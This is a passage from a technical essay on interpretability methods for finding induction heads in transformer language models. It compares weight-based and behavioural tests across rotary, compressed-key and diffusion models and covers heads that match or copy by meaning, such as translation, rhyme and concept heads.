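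In most cases the extra terms probably add to the standard one, and the head passes the weight test with a lower trace than expected from its attention. This fits Scherlis's two-layer models, where matches on two tokens added much less than exact single-token matches.

A head with no standard term could still pass the behavioural test. Suppose it does not use the current token and instead attends to positions where the token two places back matches the token before the current one. In p q r s p q r s, the current token at position 6 is q and the one before it is p. The head attends to r at position 3, which has p two places back and is the correct target. With $N=50$, the head would hit the target in 48 of the 49 rows that count. It would fail only at the start of the second copy, where the matching position comes later in the sequence. Its prefix-matching score could reach 0.98 with a standard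 trace of zero.

Replacing the current token with a token that has not occurred before would reveal such a head, because its attention would not move. There is no particular reason to think many heads are this extreme. But Saanum and Schulz find that when the current token has occurred several times before, some induction heads use the tokens preceding it to select among the tokens that followed those earlier occurrences.

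Matching on more tokens reduces ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes a head that matches on two tokens while copying c d e c d f. After the second "c d", it outputs e again because a two-token match doesn't distinguish the two occurrences. A model could avoid this error by calculating its position in the source, but the paper notes that this may be harder to learn.

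### Detours through MLPs and other heads

The trace multiplies raw embeddings by attention weights, so it includes only the direct route from token to previous-token head to induction head. In a model with MLPs, the token's representation has usually changed before either head reads it. Replacing $W_E$ on both sides with the effective embeddings $\widetilde W_E$ from the copying test gives $\widetilde W_E^\top W_{QK}W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\widetilde W_E$, which includes the first MLP's changes.

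An MLP between the two heads is harder to handle. It processes the record of the preceding token together with everything else at that position, and its effect on the record can depend on the rest, so no fixed matrix describes this step.

The record can also pass through a third head, in which case the product becomes $W_{QK}W^{m}_{OV}W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$. Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small could be such a head. It attends mostly from each position to itself, so it could transform what earlier heads wrote there, and later heads could use the result in their keys. It would then contribute to some induction circuits even though it is not a previous-token head.

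The trace would still find an induction circuit in which an MLP comes before the previous-token head's attention step, because it identifies previous-token heads by running the model. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* gives an example in its construction without position vectors, which uses the recovered positions to build a previous-token head in the next layer. A test that also tried to read the previous-token step from the weights would miss this circuit.

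A tester can average over the indirect routes instead of listing them. For each token $b$ in a sample, the tester runs the model on many random contexts in which $b$ comes just before some position, and averages the residual stream that the induction head reads at that position to get $\bar k_b$. For each token $a$, the same average at positions where $a$ is the current token gives $\bar q_a$. The table $\bar q_a^\top W_{QK}\,\bar k_b$ then shows whether the head matches equal tokens by any route, including through MLPs. However, this method no longer relies on the weights alone, and averaging hides matches that depend on context.

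The averages must also take into account the token that an induction head matches on, which is the one just before the attended token. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average attention between token types over a corpus. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average leaves the loss on real text unchanged. Around the time that induction appears, the replacement starts to increase the loss. One would expect this, since the averages are taken over only the current and attended tokens.

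### Rotary embeddings and compressed keys

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models use rotary position embeddings. Before the dot product, the model splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$. Only the difference between two positions affects the score:

$$(R_iW_Qx_i)^\top(R_jW_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta}W_K\,x_j,\qquad \Delta=i-j .$$

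Each distance $\Delta$ therefore has its own matrix, $W_{QK}(\Delta)=W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta}W_K$, and the previous-token trace becomes a function of distance, $\tau(\Delta)$. The OV circuit has no rotation, so the copying table and the previous-token head's part of the product stay the same.

Multiplying $W_Q^\top W_K$ without the rotation gives the matrix for $\Delta=0$. That distance is right only when a token repeats immediately, as in A A, where the token after the first A is at the current position. A comparison between the trace and a behavioural score should use the distance in the behavioural test, $\Delta=N-1$. For ordinary text, it is better to plot the trace over a range of distances.

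The error from using $\Delta=0$ can be large. In the usual design with 64 dimensions per head, the fastest of the 32 pairs turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about 0.00013. If a head spread its matching evenly over all the pairs, its trace at $\Delta=49$ would be a little under half of its trace at $\Delta=0$. A head that relied on the fast pairs could lose its match entirely or reverse it, so the slow pairs would be better suited to matching at any distance. The trace can also be low at $\Delta=0$ and high at the distance where the head works.

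Two other common changes are less of an obstacle to the weight test. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. One can still compute each head's matching matrix as usual, but the matrices of heads that share keys are not independent evidence. Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key to a standard length. As with layer normalisation, the scaling factor varies with the input, so the weights are a better guide to the sign of a match than to its size.

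Multi-head latent attention compresses keys and values to save memory. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, study a model of this kind with 114 million parameters. At each position the model first computes a compressed vector of 128 numbers, which all the heads in the layer share. Each head expands this vector into its values and into the part of its key that carries content. A separate rotary part carries position. Leaving aside normalisation, the score matrix is a sum:

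$$(W_Q^{c})^\top W_{UK}W_D\;+\;(W_Q^{r})^\top R_{-\Delta}W_{KR},$$

where $W_D$ compresses, $W_{UK}$ expands, $W_{KR}$ makes the rotary part of the key, and $W_Q^{c}$ and $W_Q^{r}$ make the matching parts of the query. In this model the content part has 48 of the 64 dimensions and does not depend on distance. This ought to make the trace easier to apply than in a fully rotary model, because a tester can start with the first term alone.

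S and colleagues did not try the weight test. They identified induction heads by their attention on 50 short passages of children's stories. All five heads they detected are in layer 12 of 24, with scores from 0.19 to 0.25. They suggest that sharing a compressed vector concentrates induction heads in one layer, but acknowledge that this is a guess because they trained one model once and had no matched model without compression.

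Their study does have a result that bears on pointer arithmetic, which needs a token's exact position. A linear classifier at layer 12 predicted which of 16 stretches of the passage a token came from. It was right 37% of the time from the residual stream and 22% from the compressed vector, compared with 6% by chance. So the residual stream of a rotary model carries some position information, but it is coarse, and the heads' values come from the compressed vector, which has less of it.

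### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the tokens on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only models of this kind and tested them on 256 random tokens followed by a copy, with some tokens masked. If the source contains W X A Y R and the copy contains W X [mask] Y R, the model should fill in A.

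The current token cannot supply the query here, because every gap holds the same mask token. The models solve this by using the neighbours. A first-layer head writes the token on the left, X, into the residual stream at the gap and also at the source position that holds A. An induction head in the next layer matches these two records and copies A. A mirror-image route does the same with the token on the right. For the left-hand route, the matching term is

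$$t_{i-1}^\top\,W_E^\top(W^{\text{prev}}_{OV})^\top\,W_{QK}\,W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\,W_E\,t_{j-1},$$

with the same earlier head on both sides. This is both Q-composition and K-composition.

The standard trace uses the plain embedding on the query side. At a gap, that embedding is always the mask token's, so only one row of the standard matrix affects the score. The diagonal entries for ordinary tokens don't affect it, so the trace would be uninformative whether it was high or low.

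Catruna and Radoi split the attention score from the gap to the source answer into terms, according to which components supply the query and the key. Across the selected induction heads in six models, the term in which the head's own neighbour head supplies both ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Removing the main previous-token head lowered the induction score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats (units of log probability with natural logarithms), out of a total of 3.5 to 4.7. The weights and the interventions therefore point to the same circuit.

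These models also match tokens beyond the immediate neighbours. The induction score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two. Weaker first-layer heads supply the tokens two places away, so testing only the main term would find the circuit but miss much of what makes it accurate.

For a random set of 26 tokens, the OV table of one induction head has a clear diagonal, which indicates copying. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000, however, the copied token has the highest logit for only about one source token in five. The results differ because a token in the small sample has to beat only 25 others, and few of its near-variants are likely to be among them. One in five is still thousands of times better than chance, but a test that required most tokens to be their own top output would reject this head.

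To work around layer normalisation, Catruna and Radoi replaced it with a fixed scaling, folded that into the weights and briefly retrained the models. This barely changed the two-layer models' overall performance, though their induction score fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats. The results are for the modified models, which are also small and have no MLPs.

### Is the term at fault, or the method?

Reading the weights can still reasonably be defended as a method, because the weights determine what a head does on any given input. A low trace on a working induction head means only that the tester computed the wrong term. The position table, the longer matching matrices, the matrix for each distance and the two-sided neighbour term all come from the same algebra as the original test. Olsson and colleagues never claimed that the trace covered more than the simplest case.

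Having so many terms to choose from makes false hits hard to avoid. In an attention-only model, information reaches a head by skipping each earlier layer or passing through one of its heads. Head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has five earlier layers with 12 heads each, which gives $13^5=371{,}293$ routes on each side and about 138 billion pairs of routes, before counting any MLP. Even if only one random term in a million looked like matching, there would be about 138,000 false hits.

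Most of these terms are probably tiny and can be discarded by size, but choosing among the rest usually requires some knowledge of the model's behaviour. Catruna and Radoi knew to look for a two-sided term because the mask token hides the current token, and a search for pointer arithmetic starts with a head that passes the behavioural test. A weight test chosen this way is not an independent check on the behavioural one. A match also shows much less if the tester kept trying terms until one matched than if the term was chosen in advance.

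It is fairer to name the terms in advance and report how much of the score they explain. Suppose a head scores its target 6 higher than the average position. If the standard term contributes 1 and the pointer term 4.5, the mechanism is mostly clear. If all the named terms together contribute only 1, the weight test has not explained the head. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the head is not an induction head, or that some untested term must explain it.

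We don't know how often the two tests disagree in current models. We know of no head-by-head comparison in Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Pythia, though one may exist. Such a comparison would require the per-distance matrices and effective embeddings described above, and it would be useful to publish.

### Smaller parts than heads

Some researchers think that the head itself is the wrong unit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

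$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

where piece $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, trains the pieces so that only a few matter on any input. Removing the others, in any combination, should leave the output nearly unchanged, and an adversary searches for combinations that break this.

When the method was applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, different heads carry previous-token behaviour in separate subspaces. The trace can handle behaviour spread across heads because it adds up contributions from all earlier heads. A search that tests one pair of heads at a time would measure only part of the behaviour in each test, and each part might look too weak to count.

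Bushnaq and colleagues' detailed case studies are about pronouns and brackets. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) studied induction by applying an earlier form of parameter decomposition to a toy model that has to recall which token followed a marker. The paper also describes a danger in decomposing a large model on only a few prompts. Pieces that the prompts do not need can take on new computation, so the result may be a neat circuit that the original model never used.

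The most direct result on a real language model comes from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which decomposes all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces each. In head 5 of layer 5, a query piece is active on names and a key piece is active on tokens following names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppresses the head's induction attention. The key piece depends on what came before the attended token, which fits K-composition and is further evidence against pointer arithmetic in this head. But Cao and colleagues point out that the key piece represents a token following any name, rather than a specific name such as "John". It therefore doesn't explain how the head would pick the right name out of several.

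Decomposition still leaves the problem of choosing which pairs of query and key pieces to check. In one layer, 6,144 query pieces and 6,144 key pieces form about 38 million pairs. The hope is that few are active at once. In the experiments that compare decomposition methods, Cao and colleagues allow an average of 32 active pieces per token, which would leave about 1,000 pairs to check for any two positions.

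It is also unclear how well these methods work on larger models. Cao and colleagues tested adversarial decomposition and their own method on one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They asked a language model to spot the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. Adversarial decomposition scored 0.20 and 0.22 (guessing gives 0.20), while their own method scored 0.62 and 0.57. However, they were testing a rival to their own method, and none of these scores measures performance on induction.

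Their method does better partly because it ties each piece to patterns in the model's activations. Cao and colleagues argue that this is necessary, since a weight matrix can be split in many ways and you can't tell from the weights alone which split the model uses. If they are right, finding the right piece requires running the model, so no test that uses only the weights can identify heads like these.

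Another approach is to train models that are easier to read. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study a transformer in which most weights are zero. They find that 12 to 31% of its weights have a single short description of their purpose. That is a lot compared with ordinary models, but most of the weights remain unexplained even in a model built to be readable.

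## Heads that match or copy by meaning, including translation heads

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads in large models can also perform fuzzy induction, completing [A\*][B\*]...[A] with B, where A\* is similar to A and B\* to B. In a bilingual text, for example, A\* and B\* might be English words, and A and B their German translations. A head can be inexact in what it matches, what it copies, or both, and each kind of inexactness affects the standard tests differently.

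### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues describe three induction heads from their 40-layer model:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head repeats names, phrases and whole sentences that have already occurred in a passage of Harry Potter.

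The translation head, in layer 7, helps with a text that gives the same sentence in English, French and German. In the German line, "Tempel" follows "größte" (largest), so a head doing fuzzy induction should attend from "größte" to the English "temple", which follows "largest". The head's attention roughly matches this pattern, forming a diagonal that wanders because the languages differ in word order and number of tokens.

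The test for the pattern-matching head uses short lines such as "June grape: 1". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier numbers from lines of the same type. Spreading attention evenly over all the earlier numbers would give about 25%, and tracking the category of only one of the two words would give about 50%. After "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line with "April fish", although the line with "grey bird" shares a word. (The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and layer 26 in another, so its depth is unclear.)

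All three heads complete repeated random tokens, so they are induction heads under the 2022 definition. The literal copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so a high score isn't evidence that a head matches only identical tokens.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked these examples. They looked for induction heads that also do something more abstract, so every head on the list passes the literal test. The examples don't show how many heads do fuzzy induction but fail that test.

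Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might both copy literally and behave more abstractly. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as copying English text is translating from English to English. Alternatively, the head might copy literally when it reads tokens directly and behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, which may represent an English word and its French translation in the same way.

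Scherlis reports that even in small, two-layer attention-only models, the OV circuit of induction heads copies tokens with "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens".

### What a copying score of 0.20 means

The translation head's copying score is well above chance, though it looks low. On the reading of the formula given earlier, the attended token gets about 43% of the total rise in logits over the 25 sampled tokens, compared with about 90% for the literal copying head. If a head raised all 25 tokens equally, each would get 4%.

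The total covers only the tokens in the sample, so the other 57% need not go to translations. Suppose a head attends to "cat", raises the logit of "cat" by 0.3, and raises the logits of the other 24 sampled tokens by a total of 0.4. Its score is 0.20 whether the logit of the French "chat" rises by 0 or by 3, unless "chat" happens to be in the sample. The score therefore shows that the head copies weakly relative to its incidental effects on unrelated tokens, but gives almost no information about whether it translates.

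Even when the head attends to the right word, it does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, although it helps overall. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation. The copying score counts only the direct effect on the logits, so it misses any effect that a head in layer 7 of 40 has through the 33 layers after it.

This guess is more plausible because a head can't adjust what it writes to suit the current token. If the head attends to "temple" from both the French and the German line, it writes the same vector both times, apart from its strength. The head alone can't determine the language of the next word, so something else in the model must.

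The test may also partly explain the low score, both because of the lack of repetition discussed earlier and because random tokens are often word fragments, which have no translation.

### Why eigenvalue tests misread translation

Eigenvalue positivity might seem a better test, since it uses the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary with just two words, "cat" and "chat", and a head that translates in both directions. With columns for the attended token and rows for the logits, as before, its OV table is

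$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The head preserves the vector $(1,1)$, which represents the meaning that the two words share, with eigenvalue +1, and reverses $(1,-1)$, which represents the difference between English and French, with eigenvalue −1. The eigenvalues cancel, so the positivity is 0, about the same as for a random matrix.

A head can also both copy and translate. If it copies with strength $a$ and translates with strength $b$, the eigenvalues are $a+b$ and $a-b$. The positivity is then $a/b$ when translation is stronger, and 1 when copying is at least as strong.

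| Head | $C$ | Eigenvalues | Positivity | Words that are their own top output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 | 1 | both |
| Translates | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, −1 | 0 | neither |
| 0.3 copying, 0.7 translation | $\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.7\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.0, −0.4 | 0.43 | neither |
| 0.7 copying, 0.3 translation | $\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.0, 0.4 | 1 | both |
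| Always writes French | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 0 | 1 | "chat" only |

The third head has a positivity of 0.43, which suggests a moderate copier, but when it attends to either word, it promotes the other word more. The fourth has a perfect score even though it does a fair amount of translation. The last head always translates "cat" instead of copying it, and it also has a perfect score because it leaves French words unchanged.

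A larger vocabulary made of such pairs repeats the same eigenvalues, so the positivity doesn't change. Subtracting the column means would change only one of the many eigenvalues.

The matching matrix $W$ has the same weakness. Suppose a head at "chat" attends to positions that come after "cat", and at "cat" to positions that come after "chat". The entries of $W$ for these matches are all off the diagonal, so they add nothing to the previous-token trace, even if the head attends to the right position every time.

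### Looking for translation pairs in the weights

If translation appears off the diagonal, one can look up the relevant entries, as MAPS does with its lists of word pairs. For translation, Elhelo and Geva check whether the French or Spanish word is among the 25 tokens that a head promotes most when it attends to the English word. Both words must be single tokens, which left 32 French pairs and 34 Spanish pairs for the Llama-3.1 models, and too few to use for the other models.

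| | English to French | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B: heads at or above 15% | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B: highest score | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 70B: heads at or above 15% | 2 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 70B: highest score | 0.22 | 0.47 |

These scores predict fairly well what the heads write when the models run on short prompts with normal attention. Across heads, the correlation for French is 0.68 in both models, and for Spanish it is 0.81 in the 8B model and 0.83 in the 70B model. Two heads in the 8B model and seven in the 70B model instead rank the Spanish word among the 25 tokens that they lower most.

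The lists are so short that one more correct translation can change the counts. A score of 0.12 on 32 pairs means four correct translations, and a fifth would have put that head over the threshold. The lists also only test translation from English, so they would miss a head that translates only from French or Spanish into English.

It's also unclear whether the heads that pass are translating. Elhelo and Geva's list of Llama-3.1 tokens for "water" includes "agua" and "Wasser", so a head that promoted the general idea of water might promote these words along with the English forms. Because the translation test accepts a word anywhere in the top 25, such a head could pass without favouring Spanish over English. Checking whether the Spanish word ranks above the English one would help to show whether a head is translating.

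The MAPS scores also do not measure whether a head attends to the right word in a bilingual text. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) starts from behaviour instead. It places a passage in one language inside a longer text and has the model answer in another. To score heads, it pairs each token the model generates with its counterpart in the passage, so the tokens must match in meaning rather than be identical.

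*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) ranks heads by their estimated causal effect on translation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect is 3.0 times as large in translation as in a cross-language control across all heads, and 5.2 times as large across the top ten. The translation-specific heads are in layers 13 and 14, and the top heads are largely the same for different language pairs. We would expect this overlap if the heads carry meaning and other parts of the model supply the language. It would be worth checking whether the three Spanish heads from MAPS are among them.

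### A head that matches rhymes

Translation probably involves both loose matching and loose copying. A head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models, is a simpler case because only its matching is loose. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads on ordinary text and uses it to study this head on a poem. At "gleam", which has not occurred before, the head attends to the line break after "dream". On other tokens it does standard induction.

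To find out what the head matches, Luger and colleagues use features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that a separately trained network has linked to some recognisable property of the text, such as "this word ends in an 'ee' sound". They use a dictionary of 10 million features. Each position's residual stream is approximately a sum of feature directions $d_a$, multiplied by how active each feature is there, $f_a$. Substituting this into the attention score gives, leaving aside normalisation and approximation error,

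$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j\approx\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b .$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features. For "gleam", the leading term pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line (query) with a line break after an "ee" sound (key). This has the same form as ordinary induction, with a sound in place of a token. In a similar sum for the OV circuit, the leading term pairs "the current token is a line break" with "say a line break". Luger and colleagues conclude that only the QK circuit is fuzzy, and that the head copies literally.

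They also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of different lists.

Feature attribution combines the weights with activities from a specific example. The factor $d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b$ is the same for any text, but the activities $f_a(i)$ and $f_b(j)$ come from running the model on that example. An attribution therefore explains one attention score and may not generalise. Luger and colleagues give an example from another head, which attends from the second part of a year to the "1" at its start. The attributions suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Attribution also examines one pair of positions at a time, so it can't reveal behaviour that depends on several keys competing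 for attention.

Features have the advantage of describing the information present at a position, which can differ from the token there. A table of tokens could not have explained another of their examples, in which a head attends from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a", and the later head responded to it.

### Why token tests can miss a loose match

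Standard tests may not distinguish a rhyme matcher from a literal one. Take three tokens, "dream", "gleam" and "stone", and suppose that a rhyme counts for 80% as much as an exact match:

$$W_{\text{exact}}=5\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{rhyme}}=5\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0\\0.8&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 5, 5 and 5 for the exact matcher and 9, 5 and 1 for the rhyme matcher, so both matrices have a trace of 15 and a positivity of 1. But they behave differently at "gleam" when the only related word so far is "dream". With six positions to choose from, the rhyme matcher puts 0.92 of its attention on the position after "dream", while the exact matcher spreads its attention evenly and gives that position 0.17.

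Repeated random tokens won't distinguish a head that matches by sound from one that matches identical tokens either, unless the sample happens to contain rhymes. Every word rhymes with itself, so a head that matches by sound will also match identical tokens. So will any head that matches by similarity, which probably explains why Olsson and colleagues could find abstract heads that pass the literal test. A head that matched only opposites, such as "hot" with "cold", would fail it.

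A loose matcher scores lower on ordinary text. If the context contains both an earlier "gleam" and an earlier "dream", the rhyme matcher divides its attention, and the position after "gleam" gets 0.72 instead of 0.97. A score that counts only exact matches gives no credit for the rest of the attention.

Luger and colleagues note this problem in their own induction score for ordinary text. They report that early-layer induction heads in Haiku 3.5 often copy literally and that those in the middle layers are fuzzier. They say the score is still useful for finding candidates, but it doesn't track fuzzy induction, because it compares only tokens. Ranking heads by this score would therefore tend to place the fuzzier ones too low.

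### Heads that copy whole words

Many words take several tokens, which is awkward for a head that copies one token at a time. For example, French "pommes de terre" and English "potatoes" don't divide into matching tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues look for heads that copy a word as a unit, which they call concept induction heads, and compare them with ordinary token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

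They identify the heads by activation patching, which means copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. For the concept copying score, the procedure is:

1. Write a list of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens and the first piece, "w".
2. Make a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears there.
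3. Run the model on the clean version and save one head's output at the last random token before the final "w".
4. Insert that output at the same position in the corrupted run, and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

The score is the average rise over 1,024 words and names:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\bigl[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\bigr],$$

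where $c_2$ is the second piece of the word. The head acts one position before the model has to predict that piece, so it must be passing on information about more than the next token. Either kind of head could promote the first piece, so that would not separate them. For the token copying score, random tokens replace the word, and the score is the rise in probability of the first of them.

A head could also score well by copying lists of arbitrary tokens. To test for this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third the size of those for real words and names.

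The effects are small in absolute terms. In Llama-2-7b, the head with by far the highest concept copying score, head 1 in layer 14, raises the probability of the second piece by only 0.0011 on average. A single head has little influence when the rest of the run is corrupted, so the scores are better for ranking heads than for judging how much each one contributes.

The rankings of heads by concept copying and by token copying have little overlap. The two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. The top concept heads cluster in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers.

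### Where concept heads attend

A head that copies a whole word should attend to the word's last token, because models tend to assemble the meaning of a multi-token word there. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

Feucht and colleagues turned this into two attention scores, both value-weighted. Next-token matching is the same as the prefix-matching score. Last-token matching measures attention to the last token of the word that comes next in the earlier copy. In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlate with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlate with last-token matching at 0.44. The correlations are significant in all four models, but they leave most of the variation unexplained (about 60% and 80% in Llama-2-7b). One reason the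 concept copying correlation is weaker is that a concept head may attend to "p" if the model has already predicted the word from "window" and "p".

A test on random tokens can overlook concept heads because random sequences contain few complete multi-token words, which leaves these heads little to copy in the way they normally would. Some still score moderately well. Head 23 in layer 13 of Llama-2-7b is a concept head with a next-token matching score close to 0.20, the highest that Feucht and colleagues report for this group. Whether it counts as an induction head depends on where a researcher sets the threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

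Other heads copy both tokens and words. Head 2 in layer 11 has the third-highest token copying score in the model, but it also attends strongly to the ends of words, including the "ane" of "windowpane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads just copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

Training checkpoints fit the idea that concept heads and token-copying heads are related. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training, before they specialised in concepts. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

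### Removing each kind of head

If the two kinds of head have different functions, removing each kind should damage different abilities. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the start of a second list, which the models had to continue with translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or exact copies of those words. In one version, the items were nonsense made from random tokens. To remove the top-ranked heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average output on ordinary documents.

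The results for Llama-2-7b form a double dissociation, in which each removal spares what the other destroys:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Copying English words | Capitalising | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | fails | largely unaffected | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |
| Concept heads | largely unaffected | largely unaffected | largely unaffected | drops |

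A difference in difficulty between the two tasks could explain the result of one removal, but is unlikely to explain both. The model can still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either route can copy them.

Removing 32 token heads also changes how the models copy text. Llama-2-7b begins to paraphrase, for example writing "comments on his lines" where the original has "comments to his lines". Llama-3-8b turns a Python loop into an equivalent list comprehension. This is good evidence that the remaining heads carry meaning, although the other models' rewritten code was not equivalent to the original.

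The two kinds of head are less clearly separated in some other tasks and models. Capitalising seems to draw on both kinds in Llama-3-8b. Removing concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also harms nonsense copying, and removing token heads in Pythia-6.9b also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but note that the model was trained on far fewer tokens than the others (0.3 trillion, against at least 2 trillion), so the two roles may not have separated fully.

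The concept score depends on multi-token words, so the heads might specialise in long words rather than meaning. Feucht and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment in Llama-2-7b with words of fixed length. For single-token French words, removing concept heads still hurts translation more than it hurts exact copying, but the gap is smaller, so word length explains only part of the difference.

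### Meaning and language in different heads

Some of the damage from removing concept heads could also come from the model losing information about which task to perform. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the top function vector head, a type of head whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt call for. Removing function vector heads badly hurts performance on tasks other than exact copying.

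Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between translation prompts. They took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had changed the concept without changing the output language. This worked best with about 80 heads, roughly 8% of the total.

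Patching function vector heads had the opposite effect. When their outputs from a French–English prompt were patched into a German–Russian prompt, the model produced the German–Russian prompt's original word, but in English instead of Russian. So the two sets of heads do different things as groups, even though the same head ranks first in both. This fits the earlier argument that a translation head can't choose the output language by itself.

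### Where the looseness lies

Looseness can enter through the QK circuit, the OV circuit, or the representation that the head reads. The table gives the expected results of the four standard tests when looseness enters through only one of these. No published study seems to have run all four tests on any of the heads described here.

| Source of looseness | Prefix matching on random tokens | Behavioural copying score | Previous-token trace | OV positivity |
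|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK circuit: loose match, exact copy | high if identical tokens also match | high | high if identical tokens also match | high |
| OV circuit: exact match, loose copy | high | varies with how much it also copies | high | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Input: earlier layers have already grouped similar items | varies | often low if later layers must finish the work | unreliable | unreliable |

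The rhyme matcher belongs in the first row if it doesn't need a line ending to match. If it does, it could score low on random tokens, because they contain few line breaks.

A head that matched "cat" exactly and wrote "chat" would belong in the second row. Searching the OV table for word pairs would find it, but its eigenvalue positivity could have almost any value.

Concept heads belong mainly in the third row. Such a head may find and copy a representation of a word's meaning exactly, but the match between words is loose because earlier layers give similar representations to words with similar meanings. A weight test that starts from raw embeddings can't detect this similarity. Passing each token through the first MLP helps with single-token words, but not with a word like "windowpane", because the embedding of its last token, "ane", doesn't contain the word's meaning.

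Olsson and colleagues' translation head could fit either of the last two rows, or a mixture of them. It also needs a loose match, because it has to connect a German word with its English counterpart. We can't tell from its scores of 0.85 and 0.20 where that connection happens.

Feature directions can help distinguish the first row from the third. One head that Luger and colleagues examined selects the answer in multiple-choice questions. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, so the QK circuit itself treats the items as similar. If the features had already been close in the residual stream, earlier layers would have grouped them.

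The behavioural test is also easy to adapt. One can give the model a list of $N$ random English words followed by their German translations in the same order, and measure attention from each German word to the English word after its counterpart. Multi-token words need separate scores for attention to their first and last tokens, since a concept head would attend to the last. Comparing the results with an English–English version would show how much of a head's matching remains when the tokens change but the meaning doesn't.

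## Heads that show only part of the induction pattern

Even when the repeated tokens are identical, a head may attend to the right token without promoting it, or complete the pattern only on some inputs. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) set separate cut-offs for matching and copying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed both.

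### Seven heads out of 1,024

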